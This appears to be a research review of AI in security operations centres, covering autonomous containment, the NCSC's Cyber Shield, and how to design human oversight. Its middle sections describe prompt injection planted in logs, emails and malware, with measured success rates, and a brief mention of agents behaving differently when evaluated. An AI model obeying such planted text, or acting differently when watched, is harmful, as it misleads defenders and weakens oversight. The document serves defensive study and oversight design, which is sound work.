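Security products have been able to contain attacks automatically for several years. Microsoft's version, called automatic attack disruption, combines evidence from laptops, email and sign-ins. When that evidence strongly indicates that an attack is under way, the system disables the compromised account or makes other machines refuse connections from the compromised machine. Staff can reverse either step. Microsoft reported in October 2023 that containing accounts in this way had, since August of that year, saved more than 6,500 devices from encryption by ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays.

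The figure suggests that the method works against real intruders, including some who had already obtained powerful accounts. But it is the vendor's count of its own successes, it depends on a judgement about which devices the intruders would have encrypted, and it leaves out mistaken containments. A company deciding whether to let such a product act on servers needs to know what share of its past actions were mistaken, since that share gives the probability to compare with the threshold. Buyers can measure this share by running the product in recommendation-only mode for a few weeks and checking each recommendation.

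These products follow fairly narrow rules about when to act. Researchers are also training agents to defend a whole network, but so far mainly in simulation. The best-known contests for such agents are the CAGE challenges, organised by defence scientists from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. In the second challenge, from 2022, an intruder starts on an employee's computer and tries to reach and disrupt an important server. At each turn the defending agent can examine a machine, remove malware, set up a decoy or restore a machine to a clean state. The agent loses one point each time it restores a machine, because this interrupts the user, and ten points for each turn in which the intruder disrupts the server.

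Most entrants used reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many simulated attacks and adjusts its behaviour to lose fewer points. The best agents lost far fewer than a defender that did nothing. But the contest had only two scripted attackers, one that knew the way to the server and one that explored. The winning entry, from Cardiff University, used the opening moves to identify which attacker it was facing, then switched to a policy trained against that one. This approach suited the contest, but real intruders are not limited to two known types.

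The scoring also simplifies the hardest part of the decision. With a penalty of one point and a loss of ten, the threshold for restoring a machine is 1/11, or about 9%, and it is lower if the disruption would last for several turns. The penalty is the same for an employee's computer as for a server, so the scoring doesn't train an agent to account for the much greater harm of interrupting one than the other. A good score in such a contest is therefore weak evidence that an agent would leave a real company's server alone when it should.

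### The case for letting agents act

The British government has the most ambitious public plan for autonomous defence, the Cyber Shield, which the NCSC set out on 7 July 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). "Red" agents would search British networks for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would repair them and contain intruders. The agents would also share what they learn between organisations, scan important internet addresses for exposed systems, and block known malicious domains across the country. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) adds that the agents might not need human intervention, but would stay within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators.

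The agency bases its argument on the speed of attacks. Parts of an attack that once took weeks can now take minutes, and it expects attackers to automate the whole process soon. If that happens, a defence that pauses for approval at every step will usually lose, as the bottom row of the delay table suggests. Security companies make the same case. Microsoft says AI has cut the time attackers need to find passwords, move between machines and steal data from days to minutes, and that defenders must invest in AI to keep up (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) calls for taking AI "off the leash". Microsoft sells the kind of defence it recommends, but the 2026 attacks independently show that agents can complete in minutes what used to take a human intruder much longer.

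The Cyber Shield is still a plan. The NCSC acknowledges that it "faces significant delivery challenges", and intends to start with selected defenders in government and critical industries before moving to commercial products. Some of its functions are much safer to automate than others. Scanning for exposed systems doesn't change them. Blocking a malicious domain does little harm to any one machine and is easy to reverse, but a mistaken nationwide block could cut millions of people off from a legitimate service.

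### Why defenders can't simply copy attackers

The NCSC has also published the best argument for caution. *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and "all defensive problems are political problems". Martin gives the fullest account of the consequences. An attacking agent can clearly tell whether it has succeeded, because its malware either connects to its controller or doesn't. If it fails, it can easily try again. A defending agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and it works on live systems that people depend on. A patch that takes down the company's remote access, or a firewall rule that blocks its orders, disrupts the business as an attack would.

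Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, and that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's systems and a defensive mistake that does the same, except that they can't reprimand the attacker.

The point about success is strong. If a system isolates a laptop and nothing more happens, it may have stopped an intruder or interrupted an innocent employee. A SOC can usually find out which by examining the laptop, but until someone does, the outcome gives the agent no useful feedback. Chismon's conclusion is still too broad if it covers every action. On balance, it is better for a system to take a minor, reversible step such as isolating one laptop without waiting, and for a person to answer for the rule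 that permits it. His argument does hold for patches and firewall changes, where one mistake can stop a whole business.

The NCSC recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. According to Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, the agency considers automation safe when the tool advises a person, works on a limited set of systems, and does nothing that would be hard to undo. Information Security Buzz reports that the agency also wants companies to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve. Joint government guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), describes agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe remains an unsolved problem, and the NCSC plans to publish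 a research agenda on it as part of the Cyber Shield. The agency is thus building autonomous defence while telling companies not to wait for it, which is consistent as long as nobody assumes the planned defences are already available.

Practitioners doubt that speed is the main problem. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep most important organisations from defending at machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, whose team tests companies' defences by attacking them, commonly finds weak passwords, poorly enforced login checks and badly configured systems. Heaton argues that replacing an ageing server takes a budget and a director's approval, which an AI product can't secure. MalwareTech would rather keep passwords where an intruder can't copy them and block direct connections between employees' computers, which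 most don't need. These measures are in place before any alert, so they don't require a decision about when to act.

One of MalwareTech's arguments is out of date. The essay cites an AISI test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a deliberately vulnerable, undefended network in only three of ten attempts, and estimates the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success. AISI has since tested newer models on a harder simulated network, called Zero Energy, which was built with many good security practices and had no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve attempts at a median cost of $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

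The new result still supports the essay's main advice. Even the fastest of those attacks took 5 hours 18 minutes, compared with under 13 minutes for the one on Amazon's decoy. The tasks are too different to compare precisely, and a full attack takes longer than a first move between machines. But a well-built network seems to give defenders hours, which is enough time for a person to approve a shutdown. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so the test could not show whether a SOC would have used that time. The models also had more access at the start than AISI intended.

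The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC thinks the latest models could possibly, perhaps even probably, break into some British companies' networks, and that models anyone can download will probably be as capable during 2027. The agency expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if a person or an automated system responds in time. It asks organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet and to patch the rest within hours instead of days.

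Patching that quickly is risky because it leaves less time for testing. Chismon gives a patch that took down remote access as one example of a defence that backfires. An organisation can reduce the risk by letting software install each patch on a few machines immediately, and on the rest only if those keep working. This delays the full rollout by an hour or two. CrowdStrike's update of July 2024 was released without a staged rollout and crashed millions of Windows computers.

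## How can attackers mislead or overload a defender's AI?

Attackers write much of what a defender's AI reads, including emails, files and web requests. They can make an intrusion resemble ordinary work, corrupt the data defenders rely on, plant text that a language model may obey, or set off so many alerts that nobody reaches the real one. They can also try to provoke an automatic response that harms the defender. Planted text is the best measured of these attacks. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found that it misled an older model in about 27% of cases with no defence and 12% with the strongest defence they tried.

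### Making an attack look ordinary

Disguise affects detection, the second of the five steps. An intruder can often evade both signature and anomaly detectors by using a new file, a stolen password and the administration tools that staff use every day.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that registers itself under a name resembling one of Apple's own services. SentinelLABS links the malware to North Korea. Someone uploaded a copy on 22 May 2026 to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus products. A month later, none of the products that inspect files without running them had flagged it. Apple's built-in protection did recognise it, but only by its hash, which changes if the attacker alters a single byte. Attackers can disguise emails too. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a message that seemed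 to come from the recipient's own mailbox. It also came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge senders by reputation. These cases show that disguise can work, but they don't measure how often it does.

Zaro's classifiers caught most moderately altered attacks but far fewer from unfamiliar families, which suggests that attackers gain more from using a new method than from slightly changing a familiar one.

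The usual defence is to combine detectors that examine different evidence, such as files, program behaviour and network traffic. Suppose each of three detectors catches 70% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless events, and their errors are independent.

| When the system raises an alert | Attacks caught | Harmless events flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector used alone | 70% | 1% |
| Any of the three flags the event | 97% | 3% |
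| At least two of the three flag it | 78% | 0.03% |

Requiring two of three detectors to agree beats a single detector on both measures, but the benefit depends on the detectors failing independently. If one disguise fools all three, as a stolen password might, the SOC is no better off than with one detector.

### Corrupting the data that defenders rely on

Attackers can corrupt the data that detection and triage models learn from. Detectors learn from recent activity that nobody has fully checked, so if an intruder is already in the network when a SOC retrains its anomaly detector, the detector learns to treat the intruder's behaviour as normal. If a triage model learns from analysts' decisions, an attacker could set off one kind of alert harmlessly for weeks, until analysts' closures teach the model to ignore it. A SOC can test retrained models on a fixed set of checked events and simulated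 attacks, and reject any that catch fewer of them than the current model. This works only for the kinds of attack in the set.

False threat intelligence can mislead software that combines reports. Many feeds are open to contributions, and few other sources can contradict a false report about a brand-new threat. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence based on where a claim comes from. The software gives each document a credibility score, which rises when later documents continue its discussion and when its authors have a good record. The method adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank webpages by the links pointing to them.

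Jia and colleagues planted false claims about four hacking groups, then asked a language model five questions. They supplied the credibility scores themselves. The model answered four questions correctly and gave no answer to the fifth, because the search had returned only planted documents. Declining to answer was better than repeating a false claim, but analysts most need help when a threat is new and reliable sources are scarce.

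A credible source can also be wrong. For two of the four correct answers, the highest-scoring source was Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. The test also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the scores. An attacker who knew about them could create deliberate circular reporting by publishing several false reports that support each other. A SOC therefore still has to trace each claim to its original source.

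### Planting instructions in emails and logs

Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will read it and may treat it as an instruction. For example, a web server records what each visitor sends, including fields the visitor can fill with any text. When an agent searches those records, the attacker's text enters the model's input alongside the SOC's instructions. Prompt injection can affect triage, investigation and the written summary.

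Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o-mini and artificial logs. They planted text in 120 records of attacks and asked the model to sort each record, summarise it or recommend a response. They tried four kinds of text and three defences. One defence labelled every field as untrusted data. The other two used the same labelling, but one added a keyword filter and the other added a fixed list of permitted answers. The table shows how often the most effective kinds of text succeeded.

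| Planted text and task | No defence | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of authority, sorting | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Imitated formatting, summarising | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| False claim of authority, recommending | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated formatting, recommending | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

A blunt order to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack as harmless. The model could evidently recognise the attacks, so the false claims of authority probably caused the 68% failure rate. Summaries were the most vulnerable output. The planted text rarely made the model call an attack harmless, but it often made the summary omit or play down the attack, which software that checks only the final label would miss.

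The average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers, but those averages include kinds of text that almost always failed. An attacker who knew which text worked best would still have succeeded in 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the task. The model is old and the logs were artificial, so these rates are a poor estimate for a SOC using a current model.

Newer models have done better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them from 2025. In one scenario, the planted text tried to make an email assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful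 only if the agent's reply also gave no sign of it.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. But real attackers can keep trying. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker of average skill would succeed about once in 200 attempts, which software can make quickly.

Attackers have started to use the method. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described malware containing text addressed to AI analysis tools. The attempt looked like an experiment and failed against some models. The Apple malware of 2026 contained 38 fake system messages about problems such as a full disk or an expired session, apparently meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS did not report whether they worked. The phishing campaign that Mascellino reported, found by the security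 company Barracuda, combined a trap for the human reader with hidden text for the reader's AI assistant. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was.

Planted instructions are rare on the open web. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) and confirmed instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one address in 100,000. Many were meant to stop AI from copying a site or to improve someone's reputation, rather than to aid an intrusion. In the researchers' tests, models obeyed in at most 8% of cases. The rate on the open web is a poor guide to how often a SOC will meet planted text, because a SOC's AI agents read material from people who are attacking it.

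### Why better filters don't rule injection out

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC article from December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received, whether from the SOC or an intruder.

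Labels and training can make a model less likely to follow planted text, but they can't guarantee that it won't. A filter for known phrases is weaker because an attacker can keep rewording the same request. David C therefore advises limiting the damage with ordinary software that the model can't override, and suggests that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's.

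That rule, applied strictly, would stop a SOC agent from investigating, because the agent has to read an intruder's text and search private logs. One compromise is to split the work between two models. The first has no tools, and it reads the hostile text and passes on only fixed details, such as an address and a type of event. The second can search the logs but never sees the original text. The details can't carry a new command, though they can still be wrong, as the "fixed answers" column shows.

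Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting logs or disabling accounts. It doesn't protect the agent's verdict, and neither does giving the agent no tools at all, as with Pandey and Bhujang's model. Read-only access also doesn't prevent leaks if the agent can read too much. One security tester interviewed by Thurner and colleagues found that a badly configured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, revealed every employee's salary.

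The fake error messages in the Apple malware work if the SOC's software treats an abandoned analysis as harmless. If the software sends the file to a person instead, the attacker only wastes some of that person's time. SOCs can also use planted text as evidence. Ordinary visitors rarely write messages to the software that reads a server's logs, so finding one is a reason to escalate. An attacker who needs many attempts also gives the SOC many chances to notice.

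The same weakness exists wherever a language model reads tips, because anyone can submit one. An attacker could write a tip to try to make the model's summary leave out a threat or exaggerate one. None of these tests used tips, so the success rate with them is unknown.

### Flooding the queue

Flooding disrupts triage because an attacker can create alerts much faster than people can read them. The ten-person SOC in the first section could look at about 340 alerts a day. If an attacker hid one real intrusion among 3,400 equally alarming alerts, analysts opening them in random order would have about a 10% chance of reaching the real one that day. A triage agent removes routine noise, but it would rightly escalate many of these decoys because the attacker designed them to look dangerous.

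The closest documented case comes from Google, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the programme's reviewers, so Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, says Google had warned in March of a surge of reports that included invented bugs. The senders probably wanted rewards, but their submissions still led Google to stop accepting genuine reports through the programme.

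SOC alert queues can also grow without an attacker. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. An attacker's decoys are harder to spot in a queue that is already full.

Grouping related alerts, such as the 126 from one scan in ALERT-BENCH, is the most useful defence. A SOC can also limit how many alerts from one source go to the front of the queue and keep the rest for later. Attackers can get around these limits by using many addresses, and a real intrusion may end up in a group that looks like a harmless scan. Analysts should therefore be shown any alert that differs from the rest of its group, such as a successful login after thousands of failures.

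Fusion centres are easier to flood because they normally receive few tips. Twenty-five fake tips a day would multiply a typical centre's intake by about ten, and a language model can make each one sound different. Limiting tips per caller would help, but it could block warnings from someone who keeps calling because a relative is becoming more dangerous.

### Provoking a harmful response

An attacker may try to trigger a defence because its response can do harm. If several failed logins lock an account, anyone who knows the account name can lock out its owner. If an alert disconnects a server, anyone who can fake the alert can shut the server down without breaking into it. One manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues worried that a wrong verdict could block a legitimate partner's domain or isolate a critical server, and an attacker could try to cause the same mistake on purpose. *AI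 security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn* (Sandle, 2026) describes a related danger, in which the defender's own tool runs the harmful program.

The threshold formula in the previous section doesn't account for fake alerts. Suppose four out of ten alerts of a certain kind have been real, which is above the 33% needed to justify shutting down the example server when nobody can review the alert. If an attacker fakes ten more, only four out of twenty, or 20%, are real. Shutting down the server in response to these alerts now causes more harm than it prevents, even though the software and the server haven't changed.

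Before taking disruptive action, a system should require evidence from a second source that the attacker can't easily forge. If network traffic suggests an attack on a server, for example, the system could check the server's own records for signs that an unknown program has started. This check takes time, so it suits shutting down a server better than isolating one laptop. An intruder who already controls the server may also be able to alter its records.

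Limiting the number of automatic isolations contains the damage an attacker can do by provoking them, but the attacker could use up the limit with decoys before starting the real attack. The system should alert a person as soon as it reaches the limit, and the SOC can reserve some isolations for its most important machines.

### When many organisations share a model or a feed

Suppose 100 organisations each have a 10% chance of missing a new attack. If their systems fail independently, about 90 will catch it and can warn the rest. If all 100 use the same model in the same way, they will probably all catch it or all miss it. An average of ten still miss each attack, but about one attack in ten gets past everyone, so nobody can warn the others. Attackers also have more reason to study a model that protects so many targets.

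Different models are only partly independent. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families and in 21 of their 41 scenarios. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks also transferred well between models, and the organisers warned of correlated failures. Variety still helps somewhat, as Dziemian's team published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but failed against every closed model tested. A rule-based detector that doesn't interpret language would add more independence than another language model.

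Shared feeds also concentrate risk. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence, so many defenders may depend on relatively few producers. If a feed wrongly lists a payment company's address as malicious and its subscribers block new entries automatically, they could all lose access to that company's service at once. An extraction error could cause this without an attacker. Vasan and colleagues found that three recent models separated malicious indicators from harmless ones better than fixed rules did, but the models' output still needed expert review.

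A SOC can use shared indicators to raise alerts immediately, but wait for evidence in its own logs before blocking an address that the business relies on. Avoiding every shared supplier would usually leave the SOC worse off, because it would lose warnings about attacks that others have already seen.

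## What does human oversight have to include to work?

Human oversight works only if reviewers have enough time for each decision, can see evidence other than the AI's own account, and have the power to stop the system and reverse what it did. Someone also has to check the alerts that the AI closed. Experiments support some of these measures, but most published advice rests on expert judgement. There seems to be no trial of a complete oversight plan in a working security operations centre.

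### How much people can review

An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert can review 36 in a day with six working hours. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and its agent escalates 18% of them, about the share that AIDA escalated in its main test. Reviewing those 1,800 alerts takes 50 analysts a day. If each analyst works five days a week, the SOC has to employ 70 to cover all seven days.

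Attacks were unusually common in that test. At the same error rates, AIDA would escalate only about 1.3% of alerts if one in 1,000 were a real attack.

| Share of 10,000 alerts escalated | Alerts for people to review | Analysts needed each day |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1,800 | 50 |
| 5% | 500 | 14 |
| 1.3% | 127 | 4 |

A SOC therefore has to measure the escalation rate on its own alerts before deciding how many reviewers it needs. It also needs spare capacity, because alerts arrive in bursts. A team that is fully occupied on an average day will fall behind on a busy one, when the extra alerts may be due to an attack.

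### When approval becomes a formality

If ten analysts are on duty and 1,800 escalations arrive, they can review 360 properly and leave 1,440 unread, or spend two minutes on each of the 1,800. If they split their time this way, the records will show that a person approved every decision, although nobody had time to look at the logs. Managers can look for this by tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. Someone who approves requests within seconds and never disagrees is probably not checking them.

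*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed long before it leads to a visible failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have called approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it on purpose.

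Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer of 125 actions proposed by coding agents, having labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, each review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until that chance reached 20%. When the reviewer was reliable for only the first 25 reviews, sending it every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent it 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

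Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue, and that nobody fitted the numbers to real people. The simulation also assumes that a tired reviewer approves requests. If an agent's request to install a patch expires unless someone approves it, an overloaded team delays the patch but lets nothing dangerous through. Alerts have no such safe default, because an intruder can continue the attack while an escalated alert waits for review.

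### Checking what the system closed

Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts, and a reviewer checks 300 of them at random and finds no real threats. The true error rate may still be about 1%, which would mean 100 missed threats. If a share *p* of closures are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is:

probability of a clean sample = (1 − p)^300

This probability is 5% when *p* is about 1%. Higher error rates would produce a clean sample even less often, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For any reasonably large sample, the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* checks without an error.

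Random checks alone can't establish a useful upper limit on the rate of rare misses. To show that fewer than one closure in 10,000 is wrong, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 closures and find no errors, which would take one analyst 833 days. If three of 10,000 closures were wrong, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about 9% of the time. A SOC can combine samples from many months, but the result is of little use if the model, the network or the attackers' methods have changed during that time.

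The rule also holds only if the reviewer recognises every error. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts caught 83% of wrongly cleared threats without the agent's verdict and 54% when they could see it. At those rates, the limit after 300 clean checks would be about 1.2% and 1.9% respectively, instead of 1%.

Random checks are still worth doing because they can reveal common mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Three other methods are better at finding rare mistakes.

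**Planted attacks.** Staff run harmless simulated attacks and check which of the resulting alerts the agent closes. If it escalates all 100 planted alerts, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 3%. In a SOC where ten of every 10,000 alerts are real, that would mean at most 0.3 missed alerts per 10,000. The random sample could not rule out as many as 100.

This result holds only if the planted attacks resemble the real ones. AIDA missed three of the 220 alerts from directory enumeration and WordPress scans, but it missed four of the five alerts from other attacks. A SOC that planted only those two kinds of scan would have measured a miss rate of 1.4% and overlooked a serious weakness. A SOC should test each kind of attack separately, including stolen passwords and attempts to gain administrator rights. If a system catches all twenty planted attacks of one kind, its miss rate for that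 kind could still be as high as about 14%.

Planted attacks should also look like ordinary activity to the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. A planted attack on a machine named "test-server" could therefore give a misleadingly good result.

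**Risk-weighted sampling** means that reviewers check a larger share of the closed alerts where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 closed alerts concern administrators' accounts or critical servers, and these 500 include six of the ten real threats that the agent missed. Reviewers who check 300 alerts at random would find 0.3 of the ten threats on average. If they instead check 250 of the 500 and 50 of the rest, they would find about three.

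The SOC has to correct for the uneven sample when it estimates the total number of errors. Reviewers check half of the high-risk closures, so each error they find there represents two. They check one in 190 of the low-risk closures, so each error there represents 190. This makes the estimate for the low-risk group very uncertain, but reviewers should never leave that group out.

**Incident reviews.** When a SOC learns of an intrusion other than through its alerts, such as from a customer or the police, it can trace every related alert and find out whether the agent closed it, a reviewer agreed with a wrong closure, or nobody read it in time. These reviews include real attacks that nobody thought to simulate, but they leave out intrusions that are never discovered.

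### Which actions need approval

In guidance published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026), the Five Eyes agencies recommend classifying an AI agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval where an error would have serious consequences, for instance before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. The agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs.

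Companies have adopted similar schemes. The Singapore Consensus describes Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. These examples show that tiered approval is practical, but not how many harmful actions it prevents.

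Deciding the tiers in advance also reduces disagreement between reviewers. Turan asked a language model to play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The most permissive classed 87 of the 125 actions as safe, and the most cautious only 45. Real colleagues may disagree less, but how a SOC treats a hospital server shouldn't depend on who is on shift.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that AI agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Models are often overconfident, so in a SOC the trigger should combine the model's own uncertainty estimate with something ordinary software can check, such as a failed search or a missing log. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderately risky actions, but agents that all use the same model may make the same mistake.

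The agencies advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would exclude most SOC agents, since even investigating the accountant's sign-in requires reading private records. A more practical reading is that an agent should see only what an investigation needs and be unable to take high-impact actions on its own. The guidance also sets no limit on how many approvals one person handles, so an organisation could follow it and still overload its reviewers.

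### Six minutes at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, displayed what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers had only minutes to judge it, because submarine-launched missiles could arrive quickly. They contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected a launch. After about six minutes they concluded that the alarm was false. By then about ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president on board.

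The officers could correct the computer because they had evidence that had not passed through it. If they had seen only a summary of the attack with a confidence score, more time would not have helped them much. The precautions also suited the uncertainty because they were reversible, since aircraft can land again after taking off, unlike missiles, which can't be recalled. Similarly, a SOC can isolate a laptop while an analyst checks the original logs, and wait for the result before shutting down a server.

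Investigators later traced the alarm to test data that had entered the live warning system, and NORAD built a separate facility for its tests. Staff in a SOC could likewise mistake a planted attack for a real one. The SOC should keep a register of planted attacks that the agent can't read but a duty manager can check within a minute, so that staff don't disconnect a hospital ward because of a test.

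This is a single case, and the officers were trained for exactly this decision. An analyst who sees dozens of false alarms a day is more likely to dismiss a real one.

### Closing an alert should take more evidence

AIDA has to justify each closure, and it missed far fewer attacks than the ordinary agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested. It differs from those agents in other ways too, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this rule.

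Under the simplest version of the rule, a person would review every alert for which the agent's searches return nothing, but that could overwhelm reviewers. In Tsegai and colleagues' 6,235 investigations with ordinary agents, 1,148 alerts were closed after fruitless searches. Escalating them all would have sent another 18% of all alerts to human reviewers. In a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, that would occupy about 50 more analysts. The agent should first try a different search and confirm that the relevant logs exist. It should close the alert only if it can cite records that support a specific harmless explanation.

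Chowdhury and Tanvir propose another safeguard, escalating uncertain alerts even when their probability of being an attack is slightly below the threshold. The idea is sensible, but it could not have had any effect in their simulation. They counted an alert as highly uncertain if its probability was between 45% and 55%, but the system already escalated every alert above its threshold of about 9%. The uncertain range has to surround the threshold, for example from 5% to 13%.

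### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers are less likely to copy an AI's mistake if they record their own judgement first. A decide-first procedure could work like this:

1. The software shows the analyst the alert and the original records, but not the agent's summary or verdict.
2. The analyst chooses to close or escalate the alert and notes the main reason.
3. The software reveals the agent's verdict. The analyst can then change the decision, but has to cite the evidence that justifies the change, and the software keeps both answers.
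4. If the analyst and the agent still disagree, a second analyst decides.

The Microsoft trial is the best support for this, but it tested only part of the procedure. Analysts in the control group never saw the agent's verdict, so the trial can't show whether they would have kept their own answers after seeing it. A SOC could use the saved answers to measure this itself, by counting how often analysts who changed their minds were right to do so.

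If the agent missed 3% of attacks, analysts missed 17%, and their errors were independent, the two together would miss about 0.5%. The real figure would probably be higher, because an attack that deceives the agent may also be hard for a person to recognise. Analysts working alone also raised far more false alarms in the trial, so a SOC with thousands of alerts a day can use this procedure only for a sample of alerts and for its most important systems. A typical fusion centre receives two or three tips a day and could use it for all of them.

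### Records that explain a decision

A later reviewer must be able to reconstruct what the agent did and what the human reviewer saw. For the accountant's sign-in, the log should include the original alert, the model version and its instructions, every search and its result, the verdict, and any action taken. It should also record who reviewed the case, when, for how long, and what was on the screen.

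The NCSC's interim advice on agents, published on 20 August 2026, covers much of this. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. According to *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner), the agency recommends keeping transcripts of an agent's work together with network and access logs, and making them immutable where possible. The Five Eyes agencies add that agents should have no write access to logs, so that they cannot delete evidence of a mistake.

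Tsegai and colleagues needed detailed records of each search to discover that agents treated searches that returned nothing as reassuring. But the Five Eyes agencies warn that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, so someone also has to be able to find the important steps quickly. Even a full transcript may not show why a model reached its verdict, and running the model again may give a different answer.

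### Someone who can stop it and undo the damage

The NCSC's August advice calls for the ability to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports that this may take more than ending the agent's process. Staff may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the model. The shutdown controls should not depend on a network or account that the agent can disable.

Stopping the agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. If it has wrongly isolated 40 laptops, they stay offline until someone reconnects them. The SOC therefore needs a list of the agent's recent actions, a tested way to undo each one, and enough technicians to do it. It should also send any alerts the agent was handling to a person, because they would be missed if the system closed unfinished cases.

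Staff also need permission to use these controls. The NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (May 2026, reprinted in New Business), a short article on the Five Eyes guidance, advises organisations to settle who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it before they connect it to real systems. It says these people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". An analyst who expects a reprimand for stopping an agent over a false alarm will hesitate when the alarm is real. Naming someone also doesn't help if that person is asleep or has 1,800 requests to approve.

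The NCSC's advice on stopping agents and naming responsible people is reasonable, but it is based on judgement rather than measurements of how much it reduces harm. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update does show why stopping a system and undoing its damage need separate plans, since withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed.

### Practice without the AI, and rules for changing its powers

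Analysts should regularly investigate alerts without the agent, both to keep their skills and to prepare for an outage. The study of clinicians who became worse at detecting tumours after using AI gives some reason to expect a similar loss in SOCs, but it doesn't show that occasional drills would prevent it. A SOC could test this by giving analysts comparable planted alerts every few months and tracking how many they catch unaided.

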